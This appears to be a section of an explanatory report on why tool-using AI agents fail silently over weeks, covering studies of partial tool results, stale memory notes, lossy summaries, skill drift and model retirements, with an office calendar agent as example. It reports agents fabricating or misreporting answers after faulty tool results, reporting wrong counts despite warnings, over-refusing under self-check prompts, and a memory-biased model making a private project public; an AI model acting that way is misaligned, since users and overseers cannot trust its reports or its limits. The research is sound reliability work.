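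In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied repairs of this kind after upgrades to Python, Node.js and SQLite, which many other programs depend on. Some upgrades caused errors, while others changed results without causing an error. In Python, for example, a more accurate way of adding decimals can produce totals that no longer match those stored in a company's accounts.

For 52 tasks, the researchers listed every repair that a model could build from a menu of code fragments, then ran hidden tests on each one. A check with ordinary inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs. When they added one input designed around the change in the release notes, the check accepted only 6.5% of the wrong repairs and rejected no more of the correct ones than before.

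They also let three models write whole programs. The table covers wrong programs that ran without an error on the ordinary input.

| Model | Wrong programs | Accepted with ordinary inputs | Accepted with the added input |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost commercial model, wrote the fewest wrong programs, but they were the hardest to catch. Of its 23 wrong programs, 15 passed both the ordinary check and Luna's own tests, and the added input caught only 4 of those 15. Even with that input, the check accepted a wrong program in 5.8% of Luna's attempts, compared with 4.3% of Qwen3.6's and 2.9% of gpt-oss's. A model that writes fewer wrong programs therefore doesn't necessarily have fewer of them accepted, though the numbers are small and gpt-oss often failed to return a usable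 program at all.

A model can write the extra tests, so the owner doesn't have to. In the menu experiment, Luna read the release notes but not the program, then wrote up to three test inputs for each task. With these inputs, the check accepted 7% of wrong repairs. Two smaller models did worse at writing inputs when tested later.

The method is harder to use with an online calendar. Chen and colleagues got the correct answers by running the old program on the old version of the software, which they still had. A calendar company may switch off its old version on the day it launches the new one. The agent would then need release notes that mention the change and saved examples of correct results, such as past agendas that somebody had checked.

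### Whether newer models cope better

In October 2026, Xu and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are newer than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks and removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced errors. All ten models scored lower on the altered tasks from both benchmarks.

On tasks from banking, consulting and law, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 85.5 to 80.6 and Opus 5's from 81.0 to 68.2. On longer jobs across several software applications, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 34.0 to 29.7 and Opus 5's from 32.0 to 28.3. These scores combine changes to tools with changes to the user's request, written procedures and earlier conversation, so they don't show how much a new interface alone would lower performance.

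The three most capable models lost less than half as much as the others on average, which supports the adaptation view. But with only ten models, the trend is weak enough to be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on a general index of ability, yet on the professional tasks Pro lost 4.4% of its score and Flash lost 46.6%. The researchers read 30 of Flash's failures on tasks it could do without the changes and found that it rarely questioned the altered information. An owner can't assume that a model with a higher general score will handle changes better.

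Krouse was therefore largely right that a model can work out a new interface each time. Renamed parameters did little harm even to a small model, and stronger models should handle them at least as well. But companies can still harm users by constantly changing their servers, which Krouse denied. A new tool or description can lead even a strong model to do the job worse without causing an error, so nothing triggers a retry or a repair layer.

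Interface changes may also be easier for agents to handle than wrong data. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested seven models with altered tool interfaces, unclear requests, altered results and failures during a call, and found that altered results caused the most trouble. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra, the model behind OpenAI's dots, or followed one agent through several weeks of real updates.

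## Whether agents notice wrong data that looks right

When a calendar returns only twenty of twenty-six events without an error, the agent has to infer from those twenty, or from something else it knows, that six are missing. In 2026 several research teams broke tools on purpose to see how often agents notice such faults.

### Errors and plausible wrong values

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models 24 tasks in simulated software, including a file system, a travel booking service and a trading platform. Four-fifths of the 1,920 trials were meant to include one fault. Three kinds of fault were loud: a call timed out, a tool disappeared, or a service rejected a parameter as if its name had changed. In the fourth kind, which was silent, the call succeeded but Kraishan's software altered the result, for instance by changing a number by 20–60% or dropping an item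 from a list.

| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

The last row shows that agents also reported problems when nothing was wrong, so some of the 58.8% may be false alarms that coincided with a fault. Agents noticed the three loud faults almost equally often (91.2% to 91.6%), although each required a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents react more to error messages than to the content of a result.

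A second model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had noticed the wrong data. Its judgment matched a person's in 86% of the trials that both assessed. An agent that had doubts but didn't write them down counted as not noticing, so the true rate of noticing could be somewhat higher.

The silent fault had little apparent effect on the software's final state, which matched that of a fault-free run in 60.4% of these trials. Two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. However, this measure ignores what the agent told the user. If an agent reads a wrong number and only repeats it in its answer, the user gets a wrong answer even though the software's final state is correct.

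### How a wrong result becomes a wrong answer

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files and databases, and introduced nine kinds of fault over 2,100 runs. They graded each run's answer as correct, an honest failure (the agent reported that it couldn't get the data or gave no result), or a fabrication (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact).

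The agents gave the correct answer in 19% to 68% of runs and fabricated an answer in 6% to 26%, depending on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but it fabricated answers more than three times as often (19.0% compared with 5.5%). Results also varied widely with the kind of fault.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
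| Malformed result | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

The figure for partial results is probably too low. In 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the fault changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row.

One task asked for a company's total revenue, which was $48,750. The failure went like this:

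1. The agent requested the sales records.
2. The tool returned half of the rows, in the usual format and without an error.
3. The agent added them up correctly.
4. It reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00".

The only fault was in step 2, and the agent's arithmetic was right. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion. The agent accepts a tool's faulty result the first time it sees it and builds the rest of its work on it, so the work fails too, with no visible error at either stage.

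The retry counts are evidence against another possible explanation, that agents make up answers after several failed attempts, when they are running out of steps. For persistent faults that returned an error, agents that retried the failing call at most once fabricated an answer in 20.7% of runs. Agents that retried three or more times did so in 7.0% and failed honestly in 82.2%.

This doesn't prove that retrying prevents fabrication, because the group with few retries includes runs with partial or malformed results, which gave the agent no error to react to. When a service refused access, fabrication was low (11% to 15%) however often the agent retried. When the tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabricated answer. The remaining runs were too few to show whether repeating the call more often helps.

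A further experiment gives stronger evidence because it kept the tasks and the point of failure the same and changed only what the faulty call returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with a misleading partial result, 19.8% with an empty one and 16.0% with a refusal. The content of the result therefore affects how often agents fabricate, although for the weakest model the difference between a partial result and a refusal was small (37% and 33%). The researchers also say that the kind of fault matters more than the model. Their data support this, but the kind of fault explains only about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%.

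One early mistake can affect the final answer even when the tools work correctly. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) changed one detail in an agent's first request, such as the city in a weather query or the date in a calendar query, and the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The error rate was high even without the change, partly because most of the models were older and the software didn't give them the parameters each tool accepted.

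Gurram also found that using models as judges can hide the damage. A panel of three models judging the same runs estimated an increase of only 2.5 percentage points. The judges compared the answers with descriptions such as "Event deleted" instead of the correct values. An office could have a similar problem if it asks a second model whether each agenda looks right without giving it the calendars. This problem is less of a concern for Kaynar and colleagues' results because their judge had the correct answers.

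### A first page and an empty list

On Monday 19 October, the office's agent requests London's events for the next day. There are 26, but the calendar returns only the earliest 20, the last of which ends at 14:30. The missing six include a client call at 15:00, the time planned for the joint meeting. The agent sees a free afternoon, books the meeting over the call, and reports that everyone is available. The empty calendar after 14:30 was a possible warning sign for a busy office, but a quiet afternoon is also plausible.

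An empty list can be even more ambiguous. Suppose London's administrator withdraws the agent's access. If the agent sees the calendar's refusal, it will probably report the problem. But if the plugin returns an empty list instead, the agent may conclude that London has no meetings all day.

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in commercial services. One service for finding business contacts returned 28,417 people when the job level was "vp" and none when it was "vice_president", with no error in either case. A program couldn't tell from the second reply whether there were no vice presidents or the service didn't recognize the term.

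The researchers then gave twelve models ordinary questions that required this kind of search. In 94 runs, the last search returned nothing because of a term the service didn't recognize. In 41% of these runs, agents told the user there were no matches, and in 12% they made up a figure. One answered from its general knowledge that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies. Agents tried another term in only 11 runs and never found one that worked. They guessed synonyms such as "security" and "cybersecurity", but the service's list of accepted terms didn't include them.

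These rates apply to a particular kind of service. When Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other companies' services, no search came back empty for this reason. Their remedy is to list the accepted terms in the tool's schema, which reduced failures on the worst parameter from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach the services.

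How a tool labels its reply also affects whether an agent answers honestly. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash replies that didn't contain the requested value. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value the reply couldn't support or gave a false reason for refusing. When the reply had the status "error", none of the answers were dishonest. When the status was "ok" but a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]" hid the value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest, including some that repeated the placeholder as if it were the answer. When the status was "ok" and the reply had no data, the rate was 8.1%.

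Replies that broke off before the requested value led to dishonest answers only 3.5% of the time, compared with 38.3% for partial results in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment. These rates are compatible because the missing value was easy to notice in the replies that broke off, whereas half a table of sales looks like a whole table. The calendar's twenty events are more like the partial sales table.

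Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9% by telling the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before its answer, depending on whether the tool had returned a usable value. This could help with a hidden or empty value, but probably not with the twenty events, since an agent that thinks the list is complete will write "OK". Similarly, when Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent data, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but went from 38% to 40% for partial results.

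### Where the warning gets lost

The model often doesn't receive the information it would need to notice a fault. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, traced this problem through ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases. A request passes from the agent to a wrapper (the code that turns a service into a tool), then to the service's programming interface, and then to the database. Information can be lost at any of these points on the way back.

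The researchers examined 15 databases and confirmed 91 silent failures in 198 test cases. They traced 52 to the programming interface and 25 to the wrapper. The most common problem was missing data or fields. For instance, the interface for a database of antimicrobial peptides left out the estimated activity of each peptide, although the website displays it. The wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, dropped a field showing which submissions counted toward the overall classification.

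The agent usually reported obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that its results might be incomplete. In the researchers' example, an interface returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent describes them as "the records" instead of "the first 1,000 records".

The audit's tests show that many faults begin before the agent interprets anything. They don't show that almost half of all requests go wrong, because the researchers tested faults that a model had already picked out as likely. The tests also used a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite.

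The office's calendar request could lose its warning in three places:

- The calendar service may return twenty events without indicating that there are more.
- The service may include a code for fetching the next page, but the plugin passes on only the events.
- The plugin may pass on the code, and the model may ignore it.

A better model would directly help only with the third case. In the other two, it receives the same twenty events as a weaker model, so it would have to compare them with another source or make extra requests. This limits the gains we can expect under the adaptation view, because the developer of a plugin that discards the code is best placed to fix it.

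Some services do shorten lists like this. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked 14 public research services for more records per page than they allow, and six returned fewer records without an error. Ten of the 15 services in the full study ignored at least one misnamed search condition and returned the total for the search without it, which in one case was 691 times too high. Most calendar companies weren't part of either study, so an owner would have to test the office's own service.

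### Whether newer models notice more

Kraishan's experiments and those of Kaynar and colleagues used small or older models. The evidence so far gives little reason to expect stronger models to do better.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, tested ten more recent models on jobs from a company's online shopping business. They had each model finish a partly completed job whose record contained one wrong value. In one example, a tool labels a viewer who mostly watches local football as interested in blockchain, because one of the videos mentioned it.

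Claude Opus 4.8 noticed 34% of the wrong values, the most of any model, followed by GPT-5.5 with 28%. Opus completed 77% of the jobs when the record was correct, 51% when it contained an explicit error and 40% when it contained a wrong value. These detection rates are lower than Kraishan's 58.8%, but in Zhang and colleagues' study the models inherited the wrong value instead of requesting it, and were counted as noticing it only if they also tried to do something about it.

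Agents that noticed the wrong data still often failed to complete the job. The tools worked correctly after the fault, so an agent could usually get the right value by calling the tool again. Agents that noticed the problem and called the tool again completed 66% of the jobs, compared with 39% for those that noticed but didn't. Some of the agents that called again got the right information but still failed, because they replaced it with a rule of their own or added claims that it didn't support.

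Dip and colleagues tested even newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. Each agent had to find out how many of 400 records met two or three conditions. The faulty service miscounted, for instance by ignoring a condition, and gave the same wrong number every time. The table shows how often each model reported a wrong count.

| Model | No warning | Warning that the result failed a check | Warning, and permission to answer "cannot be determined" |
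|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% |

The first column is a harsh test. The service returned only a number, so an agent could have found the fault only by making extra requests and comparing the answers. Suppose a calendar has 26 events on Tuesday, and the service ignores any condition about guests. It will count 26 events with London guests, 26 without them, and 26 in total. The first two numbers should add up to the third, so the service must be wrong.

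The results in the other columns are more worrying, because there the software around the model had made this comparison and warned the model. Sol mostly stopped reporting the wrong number, but Terra and Luna often still reported it. In a related test of seven open models, the agents' stated confidence fell after a warning and many mentioned the warning in their answers, but most still gave the wrong number. Dip and colleagues therefore argue that the surrounding software should withhold a result that fails such a check. None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra, so a dot might do better.

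Larger models may improve more slowly at recovering from faults than at ordinary tasks. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, a set of 400 tasks with simulated tools, and used it to test nine models with loud and silent faults. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-percentage-point higher success rate on tasks without faults, but only a 5-point higher rate of recovery from faults. These estimates are rough because they are based on only six models.

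Across all nine models, recovery was about 37 points lower for silent faults, where the data is wrong but looks right, than for explicit errors. Without any warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked, 49% after a single explicit error and 6% after a single silent fault.

### More reasoning and reminders to check

Two studies seem to disagree about whether reasoning helps agents catch mistakes. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families. The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but were no better at recovering. When Kaynar and colleagues prevented agents from writing out any reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%.

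Both results can be right, because Kaynar and colleagues compared some reasoning with none, while Kraishan compared models that reason at length with models that could still comment on a result before their next call. A little reasoning may let an agent remark that a list looks short, while much more may go mostly into planning the next step. Kraishan also tested only three pairs of models, and the difference was clearest in one.

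Reminders have had mixed results too. Kraishan instructed two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected, but this made no significant difference to how often they noticed a fault. When Zhu and colleagues used a prompt that warned of tool failures and explained how to recover from them, Sonnet 4.6's success rate after a single silent fault rose from 6% to 28%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 7% to 43%. Practical advice may work better than a general request to be careful, though some of the faults in ToolMaze were also easier to recognize, such as a negative number of items in stock.

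Zhu and colleagues gave the warning only when there was a fault, so they couldn't measure how many false alarms it would cause. Dip and colleagues' results suggest false alarms could be a serious problem. When they told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5% when the service was faulty. But when the service worked properly, correct answers fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because the models often refused to give a number. An office agent that behaved like this would ask the manager about nearly every agenda, and the manager would soon stop reading the questions.

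### Values that used to be right

The most relevant fault for an agent on day forty may be a value that used to be correct, such as the office agent's saved note about London time. Zhang and colleagues listed outdated values among silent errors but left them out of their tests, because an agent can't recognize one without earlier or dated evidence. The office agent's evidence might be the date it saved the note or the current time-zone rules.

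The experiments also don't show how agents handle faults that last for weeks. Most involved a single fault in a job that took minutes, and none followed one agent through the same fault every week. A careful agent might suspect a limit if London's calendar has exactly twenty events six weeks in a row. But repetition could also make the fault harder to notice, because a list of twenty events would eventually look normal.

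## How an agent's memory, saved procedures and model change

The agent that runs on day forty differs from the one the manager tested on 1 October. It has six weeks of notes, it may have saved its own procedures for parts of the job, and its vendor may have changed the model or the software around it. Any of these changes can make its work worse, even if every tool still works as it did at the start.

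### A note that outlives the tool it describes

Saved notes can help, as they helped GPT-5.4 in the MCPEvol-Bench experiment. But a note about a tool records how the tool worked on one particular day, and the agent may keep following it after the tool changes. In the office, it could happen like this:

| Day | What happens | Effect of the note |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (Saturday 3 October) | The manager starts an extra run to check that the agent can read London's calendar. "List events" returns the whole day at once, and the agent saves a note: "One call gets every event. Don't look for more pages." | The note is correct |
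| 5 and 12 | The agent makes one call per calendar | It saves a little time |
| 15 | The calendar company limits each reply to twenty events and adds a code for fetching the next page | The note is now wrong |
| 19 | London has 26 events the next day. The agent gets twenty and the code, ignores the code, and books the meeting over a client call | It causes a double booking |
| 26 | The agent shortens its notes, and this one becomes "Use one call for events". London has only 18 events | It does no harm this week, but its date and reason are gone |
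| 33 | London has another quiet Tuesday | It seems to work |
| 40 (Monday 9 November) | London has 24 events the next day, and the agent misses four | It causes another double booking |

Without the note, the agent might well have used the code and found the missing events. The mistake can also spread. If the agent saves a second note on 19 October saying that London is free on Tuesday afternoons, correcting the first note won't remove the second.

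### How notes about a person affect tool calls

Even an accurate note in an agent's memory can affect an unrelated job. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether notes about someone's private life change the parameters an agent chooses at work. In one scenario, the agent's memory mentions that the user skims novels, and the user asks the agent to merge a large catalogue with a tool that can check the data in "quick" or "comprehensive" mode. The user's reading habits are not a reason to choose "quick".

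The researchers built a benchmark, MemDrift, with 105 such scenarios from fields including healthcare, finance and law. They ran each one five times in three conditions:

- **No memory.** The agent has no notes about the user's habits.
- **Neutral memory.** The agent has five or six ordinary notes about the user's private life.
- **Biased memory.** The agent has the same number of similar notes, but they all show one trait, such as impatience, thrift or a relaxed attitude to risk.

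For each tool, the researchers listed the parameters that matter for performance, safety, security or regulation. They measured the share of these that changed to a worse value than the one the agent chose without memory. Drift is that share with biased notes minus the share with neutral notes, which separates the effect of the trait from the effect of having any notes.

With neutral notes, the rate was 0.05 to 0.12, depending on the model. With biased notes, it was 0.38 to 0.83, and all eight models showed clear drift. The problem persisted when the researchers used three popular memory programs to store and retrieve the notes. These programs often dropped the context, so a remark about novels could become a general preference for speed.

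The researchers deliberately made the scenarios extreme, revising each one over four attempts to cause as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. When they swapped notes between scenarios so that the wording no longer matched the tool's, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift but GPT-5.4 kept only 41%. The experiment used irrelevant preferences, not outdated notes about tools, and each scenario involved a single tool. It shows that notes can change an agent's choices without an error, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

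Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 tools on 288 MCP servers and flagged 10% as having parameters vulnerable to drift. They then tried to cause drift in copies of 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In one case, notes about a relaxed attitude to risk led the model to make a private code project public. In the office, an agent that had saved "the manager likes things brief" might start leaving items out of the agenda.

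### What summaries lose and add

When an agent's history grows too long for the model to read at once, the software usually has a model summarize it and continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. The office's runs are short, but an agent that keeps one conversation going for weeks may go through compaction many times.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied agents working on long programming jobs. Some agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't base the new program on the old one. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary, and about two after the tenth.

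The agents' scores barely reflected this loss. For the two models that could read the most text at once, scores hardly depended on how early the software began summarizing. The researchers argue that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In records of real programmers working with agents, instructions about how to work and what to leave alone were dropped from summaries about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues also cite COMPINT, an earlier test mostly of smaller open models, in which constraints such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" survived about 17% of the time.

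The office's agent gets its original instructions again in every run, so those are fairly safe. A later correction is more likely to be lost because it may exist only in the history. For example, the manager might tell the agent in week two to wait for London to confirm the room before sending the agenda.

Summaries can also add things that never happened. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 667 summaries that OpenClaw's summarizing method produced during tasks in simulated apps. They used another model to check whether each entry had a source in a tool's result or the previous summary. They found no source for 3.4% of exact details, such as names and numbers, and 67.7% of to-do items. These figures are upper limits because the checking model was cautious about accepting a source.

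Once such an entry is in the summary, the agent can't distinguish it from a fact. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend only the movie titles the friend had asked for. The summary turned this into an instruction to send the movie list, so the agent sent every title. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen traced, the action that caused the failure followed a specific summary entry. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in the tools' results and 3 contradicted them.

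The proposed remedy is to delete unsupported entries every time the software writes a summary. This raised the share of tasks that agents completed in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. The gain is modest compared with 29 failures out of 35, so many of those runs might have failed anyway. Where possible, keeping the full history helped more. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 78.6% of tasks in all three attempts with its full history and 64.3% with ordinary summaries.

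### When a saved procedure stops working

For its Monday job, the office's agent might save a skill (a written procedure) that includes the address of the agenda document, the name of the "create event" tool and a link to the calendar company's help page. The procedure stops working if the agenda document moves, but not if the help page does.

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, build on this distinction. They treat a skill as resting on a set of testable assumptions about its environment, which they call contracts. A change matters only if it violates one of them. Their program, SkillGuard, works in four steps:

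1. It finds every web address, version number, setting and similar detail in the skill.
2. A model decides which details the skill needs in order to work and which are incidental, such as a version number in a comment.
3. The program checks only the necessary details, against a list of known changes or live sources such as software registries.
4. If a detail is out of date, a model receives that detail and its place in the text, and rewrites the skill.

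The researchers tested SkillGuard on DriftBench, a set of 880 pairs. Each pair combines a skill with either a change or no change. More than two-thirds of the pairs should raise no alarm.

| Type of pair | Number | Should it raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| A change invented by a model that breaks the skill | 174 | Yes |
| A real change from a software registry or release notes | 107 | Yes |
| No change | 49 | No |
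| A change in formatting only | 300 | No |
| A changed value that the skill doesn't depend on | 250 | No |

SkillGuard raised no false alarms on the 599 harmless pairs. When tested on known changes, it found 76% of the harmful ones with the best of five models and 24% with the worst. A simpler program that checked every address and version, whether or not the skill needed it, found 30% of the harmful changes and raised false alarms on 40% of harmless pairs.

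Finding problems without a list of known changes was harder. Of 49 real skills, 22 contained something out of date. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, including 12 of those 22, and the researchers later judged the other two warnings correct too. But 10 of the 35 skills it didn't flag were out of date, so the lack of a warning doesn't prove that a skill still works.

A model repaired stale skills much more often when it was told what had changed. In one attempt, it fixed 10% of cases when told only that the skill was stale, 60% when given a plain description of the change, and 78% when given SkillGuard's report, although the difference between the last two could be due to chance. A repair counted as successful if the new value had replaced the old one, which doesn't prove that the whole procedure worked. SkillGuard did worst with changes to logins, detecting two of three and repairing none. All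 the skills were for programming, so the results may not carry over to office work, where fewer assumptions appear as exact version numbers.

### Three small changes to Claude Code

An agent can also get worse without any change to its notes, procedures or model. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about the quality of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the surrounding software.

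| Change | In effect | What went wrong | Why Anthropic missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent | Internal tests had shown only a slight loss and much faster answers |
| Deleting old reasoning when a session has been idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive | The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it |
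| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | The quality of the code fell | Weeks of testing had shown no loss; a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't reproduce the problems or distinguish the complaints from normal variation. The deletion bug had passed several code reviews and automated tests, and engineers needed more than a week to find its cause. All three problems were gone by 20 April, 47 days after the first change.

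The deletion bug is especially relevant to background agents because they sit idle between runs. An agent that started a new session each Monday would have avoided it, but one that resumed the previous week's session could have kept losing its earlier reasoning throughout the run. The three changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, so non-programmers could have been affected too.

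Complaints from many users alerted Anthropic. An office manager would have had much less evidence, because only six Mondays fell between 4 March and 19 April, and none of the three changes was in effect on the last of them, 13 April. A slightly worse agenda in some of those weeks could easily have looked like chance.

### How much notice companies give before retiring a model

Companies also retire whole models. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 30 September 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. An agent that started using this model on 1 October would have stopped on day 61.

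Some agents would have stopped sooner. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 23 October as the shutdown date for the older models GPT-4, o1 and o4-mini. An office agent running on o4-mini would have completed three Monday runs and failed on the fourth, on 26 October, even though OpenAI had announced the shutdown date in April.

| Company | Minimum notice | What happens to requests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
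| Anthropic | 60 days | They return an error |
| OpenAI | Six months for standard models, three for specialized ones, and as little as two weeks for previews | The model no longer accepts them |
| Google | "Advance notice", with no stated minimum | For several recent models, a newer model answers them |

The Google entry is based on Google's release notes and the June 2026 version of its *Gemini deprecations*. Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after launch for the standard models it hosts, but can retire a model with security problems sooner. OpenAI also makes exceptions for safety and legal compliance. On 14 October, OpenAI gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. Its list of retirements doesn't include a reason for the shorter notice.

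Google's approach of redirecting requests from a retired model to a newer one keeps agents running but makes the change harder to notice. On 8 October, Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was less than two months old, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An office agent using the old model would have switched to the new one from its second Monday run, with no error message. Some developers choose automatic switching by using an alias, a model name that, according to Google Cloud, always points to the latest stable version.

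Owners can't always predict which model they will get. In June, Google recommended Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the replacement for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 18 September, it wrote that its 2.5 models were not deprecated. On 2 November, it deprecated 2.5 Pro, and since 1 December it has sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. A developer who had tested the replacement recommended in June would have tested a different model from the one that now handles those requests.

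A newer model may do the job better but cost more or take longer. From 15 December, Google will send requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon, which it warns may reason for longer on complex tasks. An agent with a strict time limit could start to fail after the switch.

Where the product allows it, a developer can specify an exact model version and test its replacement before the retirement date. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a machine-readable form, so a program can check for them automatically. Someone still has to do the testing, and the warning emails go to whoever pays for access to the model. An office manager who uses an agent bought from another company probably won't receive them.

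### Expiry dates, version tags and checking again

A short expiry period would have helped with the office agent's note about "list events". If the agent had discarded notes after 14 days, the note from 3 October would have expired on 17 October, and the agent would have checked the tool again on 19 October and found all 26 events. With a 30-day limit, the note would have lasted until 2 November and still caused the first double booking.

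The same 14-day limit fails for the note about London time, which the agent saved on 1 October. The agent checks it on 19 October, finds that 15:00 is still correct, and keeps it until 2 November, past the clock change on 25 October. Working out the time in each run would be safer than saving it.

Shorter limits catch more changes but require more checking. With a seven-day limit, a weekly job has to check every note in every run, so saving the notes is of little use.

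A version tag avoids most of this work. The software saves the tool's version or a copy of its description with each note, and sets the note aside if it has changed by the next run. This would catch the new limit of twenty events if the calendar company mentioned it in the tool's description. It would miss a change to the tool that left the description the same, like the one to the AWS documentation tool in the ProbeID census. It would also set aside good notes whenever a publisher fixed a spelling mistake in the description, unless the software could tell which details each note depended on, as SkillGuard does for skills.

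The agent can also recheck the source before acting on a note. For the Monday job, this means one more call to each calendar. An agent that handles hundreds of messages a day might do it only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email. Rechecking works only if the source is complete and the model follows it over the note when the two conflict.

Telling a model to disregard unsuitable notes only partly works. When Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories, the share of important parameters that got worse fell from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 with neutral notes. A separate filter removed all the biased notes in MemDrift. But in 50 harder cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant notes, it discarded 39% of the relevant ones and let through about 10% of the irrelevant ones.

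These remedies also depend on the product. The owner of one of OpenAI's dots can't delete an individual outdated memory or give it an expiry date. Some notes also have no source to check. If an agent has noted that its manager prefers short agendas, only the manager can confirm that this is still true.

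## What testing can and cannot show about day forty

The office manager tested the agent once, on 1 October, and got a correct agenda. One success rules out very little, since an agent that got nine agendas in ten wrong would still have a 10% chance of passing. More runs would help, but showing that failures are rare takes many of them, and they only show how the agent works under the test conditions.

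### How many clean runs it takes

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that n successful runs can't rule out with 95% confidence, a tester sets this chance equal to 5% and solves for p. When n is large, the answer is about 3/n. After 100 successful runs in a row, the failure rate could still be about 3%, and a tester would need 299 to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%.

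The office agent makes only six Monday runs in its first forty days. The 3/n approximation is too rough for so few runs, but if all six are correct, the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 39% on the error rate. An agent that got 39% of its agendas wrong would still have about a 5% chance of getting all six right.

How low the failure rate must be depends on how often the agent runs. An agent that wakes every hour makes 960 runs in forty days. If one run in a thousand ends in a silent failure, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999⁹⁶⁰, or about 62%. To keep that chance below 5%, the agent must fail silently in no more than about one run in 19,000, and a tester would need about 56,000 clean runs to show this with 95% confidence.

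A run counts as clean only if someone would have recognized a failure. If the tester's check catches half of all failures, 299 runs with no visible failure show only that the true failure rate is below about 2%.

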